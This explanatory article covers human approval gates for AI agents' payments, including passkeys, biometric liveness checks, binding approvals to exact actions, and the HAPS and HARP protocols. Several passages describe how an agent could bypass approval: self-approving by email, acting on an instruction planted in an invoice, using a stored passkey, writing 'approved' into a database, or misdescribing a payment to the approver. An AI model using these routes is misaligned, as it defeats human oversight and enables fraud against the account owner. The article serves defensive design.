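Gumloop sends approval requests through several channels, including Slack. According to its documentation, the approval card shows key details but "not every tool argument", and users should also review the task. When an agent working in the background for another agent needs approval, the user can also answer by iMessage or email. The user can let the action run by replying "approve" but has to open Gumloop to refuse it, which makes approval, the riskier answer, easier for someone in a hurry.

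If the accounts agent can send email from the owner's address, it might be able to approve its own payment by replying to the approval request, unless the platform guards against this. Vuppala argues that confirming a higher-risk request should require something the agent cannot produce, such as a passkey or a biometric check.

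## What does a fingerprint or face scan on the phone prove?

The firm's owner reads the request for €4,200, presses "Approve", and gives her fingerprint when her phone asks for it. In the usual design, the approval server then receives a digital signature and a short record of the checks the phone made, but not the fingerprint itself.

### How a passkey confirms an approval

The phone signs with a passkey, a private key that the owner has to unlock before each use. The key either stays on the phone or is shared through the owner's account with the phone's maker. The main standard for passkeys is WebAuthn. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) made Level 3 of WebAuthn a formal Recommendation on 25 August 2026 and published the first draft of Level 4, *Web Authentication* (2026), three weeks later.

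When the owner registers her phone, it creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to the server, which can use it to check signatures but not to make them. Each approval then takes five steps:

1. The server generates a long random number, called a challenge, and sends it to the phone.
2. The phone compares the owner's finger or face with a template, the mathematical description it saved when she set up the sensor.
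3. If the two match, the phone's secure hardware permits the use of the private key.
4. The key signs the challenge, the address of the site that asked, and the record of checks.
5. The server checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the challenge is the one it sent.

Without a new challenge each time, someone who recorded one approval could send it again. W3C recommends that a challenge last about as long as the user has to respond, which is five minutes in its sample code. The payment request may stay open for four hours, so the server should create the challenge when the owner presses "Approve", not when the gate first holds the payment.

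The key also works only for the site that registered it, so a fake approval page at another address can't get a usable signature. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of guideline SP 800-63B-4 from the US standards agency NIST, classifies WebAuthn as phishing-resistant for this reason. Codes that people type in by hand do not qualify.

Some passkeys never leave one device, while others sync to all of a user's devices. A synced key survives the loss of a phone, but someone who takes over the owner's cloud account may be able to load it onto their own phone. The signed record shows whether a key can sync, so the firm could refuse syncable keys for large payments. NIST disallows them at its highest level of assurance.

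### What the server receives about the user

The signed record has separate flags for user presence and user verification. Presence means someone interacted with the device, typically by touching it. Verification means the device checked a fingerprint, face, PIN or password.

The same flag covers every verification method, so by itself it doesn't show the server which one the owner used. If her finger is wet and she types her PIN instead, the flag is the same. This protects her privacy, and a break-in at the approval server can't expose her fingerprint because the server doesn't have it. But a firm that advertises "fingerprint-approved payments" can't tell from this flag alone whether the owner used her fingerprint.

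By default, WebAuthn verifies the user only if the device can do so, and otherwise accepts a touch. A developer who leaves this setting unchanged might not get verification at all. An approval server for payments should require verification and then check the "user verified" flag in each response.

According to W3C, verification shows that the same user performed each signing with that key. It does not give the server the user's name. The link to the owner comes from registration, so if the bookkeeper had registered his own phone under her name, the server would accept all his approvals as hers.

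### When a provider judges the face

A bank or an identity company can also examine the face itself. The customer takes a selfie, and the provider's software compares it with a reference from enrolment. The software also runs a liveness check, which tests whether the sample comes from a living person at that moment. Without it, a photo of the owner from the firm's website might pass. In an active check the customer does something for the camera, while a passive check only analyses the image.

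| | Passkey on the phone | Remote face match with liveness check |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the sample | The phone | The provider |
| What the server side stores | A public key | A reference for the user's face |
| What it assumes | Only the right person can unlock the key | The camera images are genuine and the right person enrolled |
| Typical failures | Another person knows the PIN or has enrolled a finger | A fake passes, or a genuine user fails |

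NIST prefers comparison on the device because an attack on a central system can affect many more people. The advantage of remote comparison for a bank is that the bank doesn't have to trust whoever set up the fingerprints on the customer's phone.

Liveness checks vary greatly in quality. In 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security tested 18 of them in its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of the 12 passive systems met the minimum standard for stopping fakes. Three of the six active systems did, but most active systems turned away too many genuine users. Three of the stronger results were:

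| System | Fakes accepted | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |
| Idemia Public Security (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| An active system the test did not name | 0% | About 6% |

Idemia's check took 23 seconds on average. Paravision's took 2.3 seconds, but the testers timed only the software for passive systems, so the two times are not comparable.

Retries need a limit even when the error rate is low. If a fake has a 1.7% chance of being accepted on each attempt and the attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 16% chance of getting in within ten attempts. Real attempts are probably not independent, since a mask that works once is likely to work again.

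Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that in an earlier round of government tests, one system failed on 88% of attacks that used a screen or a printout, compared with a median of 2%. Error rates also differed between phone models. Systems with very different failure rates are all called "liveness detection", so a bank should ask for a product's own test results.

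These tests used fakes held up to a camera. In an injection attack, the attacker instead bypasses the camera and feeds recorded or generated images straight into the software. A low rate in the RIVR liveness results is not evidence that the software resists injection attacks.

Face matching is a separate task from detecting fakes. RIVR tested face matching on consumer smartphones with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of 16 systems met all the minimum standards and five met the stricter goals. Those systems compared selfies with identity documents, so the results may differ when a selfie is compared with an earlier selfie.

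For biometrics that unlock a key, NIST's guideline for US government services requires a false match rate of no more than one in 10,000 in every demographic group, and recommends that the system reject genuine users less than 5% of the time. It also requires systems to check for fake faces and recommends that they check for fake fingerprints. These standards apply to systems that follow the guideline and don't show how well the owner's phone performs.

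### Four claims behind one green tick

The tick on the owner's screen could stand for any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it | How it could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone touched the device | Presence flag | Anyone holding the phone could have done it |
| The phone verified its enrolled user | Verification flag | A colleague knows the PIN |
| A living person was present | Liveness result | A mask or an injected video passed |
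| That person meant to approve this action | Confirmation of the payment's exact details | The person didn't read them, or the screen was wrong |

People often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another. In *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask*, Gervais gives the example of an agent trying to send a confidential customer file to an outside adviser. The system matches a face to an employee's template and labels the transfer "human-approved". But the face could have come from a recording, and even a live face doesn't show that the employee agreed to send this file to this recipient.

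NIST has a narrower concept, authentication intent, which a process demonstrates if the user has to respond explicitly to each request. Requiring a response makes it harder for malicious software to use the key without the user noticing. Pressing a button on a security key demonstrates intent, but a face scan may not, because a phone's front camera can capture a face while the user is doing something else. A user has to look at her phone to read the payment details, so a scan could succeed before she has decided whether to approve the payment. In such cases NIST requires a separate action, such as a tap.

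The guideline also requires the user to confirm a payment in a separate step from unlocking the phone, even if both steps use the same finger or PIN. A thief who grabs an unlocked phone would still have to pass a second check to approve one.

Intent to authenticate doesn't prove the last claim in the table. The owner may deliberately touch the sensor just to dismiss the prompt. W3C's standard defines user consent as including reading and understanding the prompt, and it describes a signature as the device's assertion that the user has consented to a transaction. The device can detect a touch and compare a fingerprint, but it can't detect whether she read anything. The basic signature covers a random challenge and doesn't include the €4,200, so tying it to the payment takes further work.

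Gervais, who runs a technology company, wants products to state which of these things they observed. The firm's log could record "passkey, user verified, no liveness result" next to the details the app displayed. He also wants records to distinguish a fresh confirmation from an action that ran under an earlier rule. Otherwise, a €60 payment that the gate allowed automatically might appear in an audit as one the owner approved in person.

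### What the step adds against an agent

The strongest reason to require a passkey or biometric check is that it stops the agent from approving its own requests. Suppose the accounts agent can use a browser on the office computer, where the owner is logged in to the approval page. If approval takes one click, the agent can make that click, perhaps because of an instruction planted in an invoice. It can't approve a request that the owner's phone must sign, because the phone signs only after she scans her fingerprint.

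This protection depends on where the key is stored. WebAuthn allows software on an ordinary computer to hold passkeys and sign with them. If the owner's passkey is in a password manager on the office computer, an agent that controls the computer may be able to operate the password manager too. The signature would be valid, and the software might record that it had verified her even if it had not.

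Attestation offers a partial defence. When a device registers, it can send a signed statement about its type, which the server can use to judge how far to trust the flags. The firm could accept only keys from known types of phone or hardware security key. A simpler option is to register the owner's phone in person and refuse any other device.

The gate must also check the signature. If it only looks for the word "approved" in a database, an agent that can write to that database can get an action approved without a signature.

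Account recovery codes sent to the firm's mailbox carry the same risk as registration links, because the agent could read them and use them to get into the account. NIST bans email as a second channel for authentication but still allows recovery codes by email, so this firm should have them sent to a mailbox that the agent can't open.

A fingerprint or face scan does not prevent the agent from sending the owner a bad request. W3C warns that if a device accepts remote requests, an attacker can trick the user into authorising a malicious one, even though the device checks that the user is present. Approval by phone depends on remote requests because the owner is away from the computer.

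Suppose she refuses 17% of wrong payments when approval takes only a tap. If the fingerprint doesn't change how carefully she checks, she will still approve the other 83%, each with a valid signature. For the forged invoice, the log will prove that her phone approved the payment, but not that she compared the account number with an old one.

### Does a fingerprint make people read more carefully?

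A fingerprint check might make people more careful about what they approve, because it interrupts a careless tap and people may associate it with serious matters such as banking. But many people use the same gesture all day to unlock their phones, and a face scan can take less effort than pressing a button. Gervais warns that constant prompts could turn the confirmation into a habit.

For logins, NIST no longer accepts prompts that ask the user to approve if the codes on two screens match, because users may approve without comparing them. The user has to transfer the code instead, as in number matching. Approving a payment with a fingerprint is more like the rejected method, since the phone's owner can do it without reading the payment details.

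Vendors also advertise speed. Token, which makes a card with a built-in fingerprint reader, says a login takes less than two seconds, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (2026). That speed is useful for a login, but for a payment the relevant time is how long the person spends reading the request.

Neither NIST's requirements nor the announcements of the products below include figures on whether a biometric step changes what people refuse. The comparison suggested for watches and phones could also test this if half the participants confirmed by tap and half by fingerprint. A firm without such figures should assume that the fingerprint doesn't change the catch rate, and value it for keeping impostors and agents out.

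### Three products from 2026

Several companies now sell biometric or passkey approval for agents' actions. The account below is based on vendors' claims reported in the trade press.

HYPR's AgentPass connects agents to a company's tools through a gateway, according to Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows*. Agents start with no permissions, and the gateway keeps the tools' passwords and gives agents only short-lived access. For a sensitive operation, it sends a request to the agent's human supervisor, who confirms with a passkey. As with any passkey, the supervisor may have unlocked it with a PIN instead of a fingerprint or face scan.

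AgentPass can route and block coding agents' traffic on macOS, but on Windows 11 it mainly reports what they do. A firm with Windows computers would therefore need to find out which of its agents' actions can bypass the gateway.

Trust Stamp's Knowing Consent, a product for banks, checks the customer's face remotely. The customer enrols once. When an agent starts a transaction that needs approval, the customer gets a prompt by text message, email or push notification and takes a live selfie. Biometric Update's *Trust Stamp adds biometric consent checks for AI agent transactions* reports that the software matches the face, checks for liveness and is designed to show the transaction's details first.

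This covers more of the four claims than a passkey's flags do, if the liveness check is good. The report gives no error rates for that check. Trust Stamp says more than 100 financial institutions are integrated with its wider platform, but they don't necessarily use Knowing Consent.

Proof's x401 adds a verified identity to the phone's biometric check. A participating website that receives a request from an agent can ask for evidence of who is behind the agent and what that person approved. The user reviews the action and confirms it with the phone's biometrics. A key in protected hardware then signs a statement linking the person's identity to the terms. Biometric Update reports that the website can verify the statement independently.

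That would give the website a name, which WebAuthn alone does not. The display may be the weak point, because in the published description the agent presents the action to the user. If the agent could also write the summary, it might describe a payment to a new account as a routine one. The user would be safer if the phone displayed the terms directly from the data the key is about to sign. The trade report doesn't say whether x401 works this way.

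### PINs, shared phones and people who can't use biometrics

NIST requires services to offer an alternative to biometrics at all times, and a PIN can fill that role. People tend to think of the PIN as the weaker option, but against a stranger with a stolen phone this isn't necessarily so. The limits in NIST's guideline imply the following chances, if attempts are independent and the PIN is random:

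| Method | Attempts | Stranger's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint at the maximum false match rate | 5, before a forced delay | 1 in 2,000 |
| Fingerprint at the maximum false match rate | 50, before the phone disables it | 1 in 200 |
| Four-digit PIN | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Six-digit PIN | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |

The fingerprint figures are for a sensor that doesn't detect fakes, and a good sensor may do far better than the maximum rate. People also choose easily guessed PINs such as 123456. The bigger problem for a small firm is a colleague who has watched the owner type her PIN and can enter it on the first attempt.

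A similar problem can arise without theft when people share a phone. W3C notes that some devices let several people enrol their fingerprints or use the same PIN, and its standard treats all of them as one user. If the owner's husband has enrolled a finger on her phone, he may be able to approve the €4,200 payment, and the server will record the approval as hers.

The risk is greater if the firm requires two approvers. The owner and the bookkeeper could each register a passkey on the same office phone, and anyone who knew its PIN could then give both approvals. NIST tells public services to let several people register the same device, because families often share a phone. For payments that need two people, the firm should instead insist on separate devices.

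Some people can't use a given biometric, for example because manual work has worn down their fingerprints, and for others it works unreliably. Paravision, whose system led the passive group in the RIVR test, writes that the department found higher error rates among older users for some active liveness checks. NIST treats a 5% rejection rate as a ceiling. At that rate, a user who approves 20 payments a month would be rejected on the first try about once a month, and could usually try again.

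Typing a PIN instead of scanning a fingerprint or face keeps most of a passkey's protection, because the user still needs the registered phone and its key. A remote face check has no built-in fallback like this. If the bank's alternative to a selfie is a phone call in which an employee asks for a date of birth, a fraudster can fail the selfie on purpose and then phone the bank.

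## How is an approval tied to one exact action?

Suppose the firm's owner confirms that the account number is the supplier's usual one and approves the €4,200 payment with her fingerprint. Two minutes later an email arrives with a "corrected" invoice listing a different account, and the agent updates the invoice record. If the gate stored her answer as "invoice 1047: approved" and looks up the account number only when it sends the money, the payment goes to the new account.

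The fingerprint check worked, but the owner had approved a different payment. Tsipursky gives a similar example in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*. An employee approves a purchase of machinery with a face scan, and two minutes later the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different shipping address. A better sensor or a stricter liveness check would not help in either case. The approval needs binding, which ties it to the exact details of one action and makes it void for any other.

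### How binding works

Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, sets out one design in detail. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document with no official standing, and its author works for the company behind the protocol. The basic method is simple:

1. The gate writes the action in a fixed form, so that the same payment always produces the same text.
2. It computes a hash of that text. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, and changing one digit of the account number gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash under SHA-256, the function Schrock uses.
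3. It puts the hash into an approval record, along with a random number for one-time use (a nonce) and an expiry time.
4. The owner's phone shows her the payment and signs the record if she approves.
5. Before paying, the gate computes the hash again from the payment it is about to send, and compares the two.
6. It marks the nonce as used, so the approval can't work twice.

In pseudocode:

```
approve(payment):
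    action = fixed_form(payment)
    approval = {
        action_hash: SHA256(action),
        approver:    "owner",
        valid_at:    "the firm's payment gate",
        nonce:       new random number,
        expires_at:  now + 15 minutes
    }
    show action on the owner's phone
    if she refuses: stop
    signature = phone signs SHA256(fixed_form(approval))

execute(payment, approval, signature):
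    action = fixed_form(payment)
    if the signature does not fit the approval:   refuse
    if approval.valid_at is not this gate:        refuse
    if now is later than approval.expires_at:     refuse
    if SHA256(action) ≠ approval.action_hash:     refuse
    in one uninterrupted step:
        if the nonce is already used:             refuse
        mark the nonce as used
    send action to the bank
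```

The table applies this to the invoice before and after the change. The hashes are invented and shortened.

| | What the owner approved | What the agent asks to send later |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | EUR 4200.00 | EUR 4200.00 |
| Account | DE02 1001 0010 9307 1186 03 | DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00 |
| Invoice | 1047 | 1047 |
| Hash | 7c1e…a90b | e35f…41d2 |
| Result | Paid | Refused |

After the refusal, the gate can create a new request that shows the owner both account numbers. As a precaution, it can also cancel the first approval, because a sudden change of account is a good reason to phone the supplier. Binding would not help if the original request she approved had already contained the forged account number.

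Two identical payments have the same hash, so without the nonce the gate could pay the supplier twice on one approval. The gate marks the nonce as used before contacting the bank, so it can't pay again on the same approval if the bank's reply is lost.

Schrock's fixed form standardises only the order of the fields and the spacing, so it has to start from the standardised amounts that the rules engine uses. If "4200" appears in place of "4200.00", the hashes differ and the gate blocks a valid payment, which is annoying but safe.

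A hash protects only the data that goes into it. If an agent asks to email report.csv and the approval covers just the file name and the recipient, the agent can replace the contents afterwards. The approval needs to include a hash of the file's contents. Approval of a command that runs a program stored in a file needs to include a hash of that file too.

In the strongest form of Schrock's design, the system that carries out the action, which here would be the bank, verifies the approval. If only the firm's gate verifies it, the gate has to keep the bank credentials away from the agent and send exactly the data it hashed. If the gate read the invoice record again just before sending, the original problem would return.

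Gervais, in *What proof of human presence must mean*, recommends using altered requests to test whether an approval is tied to one exact action. The tester obtains a valid approval, then changes the destination, uses the approval after it expires, reuses it or presents it to another service, and each attempt should fail.

### What the approver sees

The owner relies on the text on her screen, because she can't tell from a hash what it covers. If the agent wrote that text, it might say "usual monthly payment to Supplier Ltd" while the hash covers a transfer to a stranger, and all the checks in the pseudocode would still pass.

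The app should therefore take the amount, account number and payee it displays from the same structured data that the gate will execute. Ideally the phone receives that data, computes the hash itself and displays the fields from the same copy. If the server sent a sentence and a hash separately, the phone couldn't check whether they matched. Schrock requires a faithful, readable display of the action at the moment of signing.

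Schrock lets the agent attach to its request one of six reasons for asking, such as an irreversible action or an unfamiliar payee, and a note of up to 280 characters. The signature covers both, so the record later proves which reason was part of the request, though not that it was true. The phone should clearly label the note as the agent's and show it apart from the payment details.

Few people would read the exact text of a long script on a phone. The phone could show a statement of the script's consequence above the text, like those Hossain and colleagues tested, if software independent of the agent produces that statement.

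### Binding in European payment law

Banks in the EU already have to bind approvals, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls dynamic linking. Article 5 applies when a customer has to confirm an online payment with two independent proofs. The customer's confirmation generates an authentication code, and the bank must ensure that:

- the payer is aware of the amount and the payee;
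- the code is specific to both;
- the code it accepts corresponds to the amount and payee the payer agreed to;
- any change to either one makes the code invalid.

Under Article 4, the bank may accept each code only once. The bank must also protect the information on the payer's screen against tampering. If the payer uses a phone or another multi-purpose device, the bank must take measures in case someone has compromised the device.

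The code can be a one-time password, a digital signature or another cryptographic proof, because the regulation does not prescribe a technology, as the European Commission (2018) explains in its introduction to the rules. The European Banking Authority says the payer's device does not have to compute the code. A bank can therefore comply with a code generated on its own server, but in a dispute between the bank and the customer, such a code is weaker evidence than a signature from a key that only the customer holds.

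These rules were still in force in early December 2026. If the owner's bank asks her to confirm the €4,200 transfer in its own app, a later change of account should void that confirmation, even if the firm's gate doesn't tie approvals to exact actions. But one of the exemptions may allow the bank to skip the confirmation. Article 5 also covers only the amount and the payee, so the agent could change the invoice number in the reference field without voiding the code. The regulation doesn't help with an agent that deletes files or emails customer data.

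### Secure Payment Confirmation

W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) applies the same idea to passkeys in web browsers. A bank could put the payment details into the challenge that an ordinary passkey signs. W3C objects that the challenge exists to stop replays, that every bank would invent its own format, and that the browser wouldn't show the customer the details.

A firm that builds its own gate and phone app can accept the first two objections. It can use the hash of the approval record as the challenge, and the hash stays unpredictable because the record contains a nonce. The third objection still applies, because a valid signature doesn't prove what the app displayed.

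With Secure Payment Confirmation, the browser displays the payee and the amount, and the shop's web page can't bypass this display. The browser then includes both in the data that the passkey signs. The bank has to compare the signed details with the payment it expects. W3C gives the example of a dishonest shop that tells the bank it is charging $100 but has the browser show the customer $1. The signature is genuine, so the bank can detect the fraud only by comparing the amounts.

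The standard suits payments to a web shop better than payments of a supplier's invoice. It identifies the payee by a name, a web address or both, and has no separate field for the payee's bank account. A signature over "Supplier Ltd" and €4,200 would still match if the account number changed, unless the firm had included the number in the payee's name.

The specification is also unfinished. W3C (2023) announced in June 2023 that it had become a Candidate Recommendation, a late stage before formal approval. The draft of 2 July 2026 is still at that stage, and W3C wants two independent implementations that work together before advancing the specification. Gervais reported the same status in October.

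### HAPS and the Cerbos integration

The Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS) applies binding to agents' actions in general. iProov, a company that sells biometric identity checks, published it on 17 September 2026 and calls it experimental. The open-source release on GitHub includes test data and a partial implementation. HAPS is aimed at agents that stay within their permissions but do something nobody intended, for example because of a planted instruction.

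HAPS divides the work between three parties. The organisation that uses the agent decides which actions need approval and how strong the evidence must be. A provider confirms that a person was present and approved the action. Biometric Update's *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* describes this confirmation as a provider's assertion bound to a machine-readable action. Whoever controls the action checks the assertion before letting the action proceed.

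The specification lets each provider choose how to prove that a person was present. iProov uses its own face and liveness check, but others could use a different method. That makes HAPS easier to adopt, but it also means a buyer can't tell from the label "HAPS-compliant" how hard an approval is to fake.

On 22 October iProov launched a hosted service that works with Cerbos, a policy engine, and agentgateway, an open-source gateway for agents' traffic. With this setup, the invoice payment would go as follows:

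1. The agent sends its request through agentgateway, which asks Cerbos for a decision.
2. A Cerbos rule, such as one for payments above €500, requires human approval. The payment goes on hold and iProov's service receives the request.
3. The service shows the owner the exact payment, and she approves it and completes a face check.
4. iProov issues a signed credential that is valid once, for that payment only.
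5. The payment goes ahead if it still matches the credential. A different amount or destination blocks it.

The rules stay in Cerbos, so a firm can change its €500 limit without reinstalling the gateway. Cerbos's guide to agentgateway uses refunds as the example, with one rule for refunds above the caller's limit and another for refunds for a customer ticket that isn't part of the agent's task. If the gateway can't reach the policy engine, it blocks the action.

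In this arrangement iProov signs the credential, whereas in Schrock's design the approver signs with their own key. The firm has to trust iProov's service to show the right payment and recognise the right face, and anyone who took over the service might be able to issue approvals. Schrock's approach avoids this because the company that runs the approval system never holds the approver's key. However, the remote face check protects better against a colleague who knows the PIN to the owner's phone.

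iProov's chief executive, Andrew Bud, argues that the process is safe from impersonation because agents "will never have faces". That holds only if the liveness check resists injected video of the owner's face. iProov's two announcements give no error rates for the service and no evidence on whether approvers refuse more harmful requests. Biometric Update's *iProov brings liveness proof to AI agent authorization with HAPS implementation* also relies on statements from the companies involved.

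HAPS has many rivals. HARP, the Human Authorization & Review Protocol, requires a signed decision on the hash of each sensitive action, and a program on the user's computer checks that decision before anything runs. A companion draft by Schrock lists nine other drafts that allow for evidence of human approval. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, says standards are normally much more mature when NIST starts this kind of project. A firm that adopts one of these formats now may have to replace it later.

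### Ranges, batches and plans

Exact binding is sometimes too strict. If the supplier has yet to add freight costs, the owner may be happy to pay anything up to €4,500. She can sign a set of limits instead of one payment:

```
account     = DE02 1001 0010 9307 1186 03
invoice     = 1047
currency    = EUR
amount      ≤ 4500.00
payments    = 1
expires_at  = today, 18:00
```

The signature now protects the limits, and the gate checks the payment against them instead of comparing its hash. Tsipursky recommends voiding an approval when the terms change "materially", but a program can apply that rule only if someone has already defined the word, as the €4,500 limit does here. The owner should assume that the agent will use the whole range, so she is in effect approving €4,500. This tolerance on the amount puts another €300 at risk, but she could lose the whole payment if the account were allowed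 to vary too. Article 5 allows no such range for an ordinary transfer, so the bank would still need her to confirm the final amount.

For a batch of payments, Article 5 requires the code to be specific to the total and the payees. Read literally, this would let someone swap a €4,200 payment to the supplier with a €300 payment to a courier, because the total and the payees would stay the same. The firm's gate should hash each payment separately and have the owner sign the list of hashes. If one of 14 invoices then changes, the gate can pay the other 13 and ask her about the changed one.

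Someone asked the European Banking Authority how a bank can bind an approval to every account number in a batch file, which may contain thousands. Hashing makes this easy because a hash is the same length for one payment or 10,000. Having a person check the payments is harder, since nobody will read 10,000 account numbers on a phone.

A plan is harder to tie to exact actions than a batch is. HARP's *Spec Overview* includes plans among the items a person can review and sign on a mobile device. The signature proves which plan the owner approved, but the gate has to allow or block individual tool calls. If the plan lists exact payments, the gate can match each call to an entry. If it contains a step such as "pay this month's supplier invoices", a person or a model reviewer has to judge whether a given payment is covered, and the signature doesn't help with that. A signed plan can therefore authorise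 the steps it specifies exactly, but the other steps still need their own approval.

### How long an approval should last

Binding an approval to a payment fixes the payment's details, but the circumstances can still change after the owner approves it. A short expiry leaves less time for such changes. Schrock's example approval is valid for 15 minutes, and Tsipursky suggests five minutes for a narrowly defined action. In Secure Payment Confirmation, a request for a signature can stay open for at most an hour.

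In Schrock's example, the 15 minutes include the time the approver takes to answer, so the time limit for the firm's owner should start only when she opens the request.

Very short time limits also cause problems. If the bank's system is down for 20 minutes, a 15-minute approval expires and the owner has to approve the same payment again. A payment scheduled for Friday needs an approval that lasts until Friday and includes the payment date in the signed details. The longer an approval lasts, the more the gate's recheck just before payment matters. Schrock also ties each approval to the exact version of the rules in force, so the approval no longer counts once the owner changes the rules.

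### What the record should keep

Three months later, an accountant or the bank may want to know what the owner approved. Tsipursky would record the agent, the limits of its authority, the person who decided, the version of the transaction on the screen and the decision. Together with the data from the binding steps, the record for the invoice might contain:

| Entry | For the €4,200 payment |
|---|---|
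| Request | The accounts agent, its task and the time |
| Display | Amount, account, payee and invoice number as shown, plus the agent's note |
| Rule | "Hold payments above €500", with the version of the rules |
| Decision | Approved on the owner's registered phone, user verified, 13:04 |
| Approval | Signature, nonce and expiry time |
| Execution | What the gate sent, its hash, the time and the bank's reply |

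The hash alone would not be enough, because nobody can recover the readable payment from it. The log also needs to record refused requests, expired requests and payments that the gate blocked after a change. These blocked payments may be the first sign of fraud.

Whoever runs the approval system could alter an ordinary log. In Schrock's design, the log combines the hashes of its entries into one signed value. An outsider with a copy of that value can check whether an approval was in the log when the value was signed, without access to the firm's systems. The check doesn't show whether the firm has since cancelled the approver's key. Like any passkey signature, the approval identifies the owner only if the firm registered the right phone.

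The record needs protection because payment details can reveal a firm's business relationships. Both Gervais and Tsipursky advise against storing raw face images or fingerprints in the record. Replacing an account number with its hash is not enough to hide it. A German account number has at most ten digits once the bank is known, so a computer can hash all ten billion possibilities and look for a match. To guard against this, Schrock adds a random value, called a salt, to sensitive details before hashing them. The system that makes the payment needs the salt to repeat the calculation, but the firm can leave the salt out of the copy it gives to outsiders.
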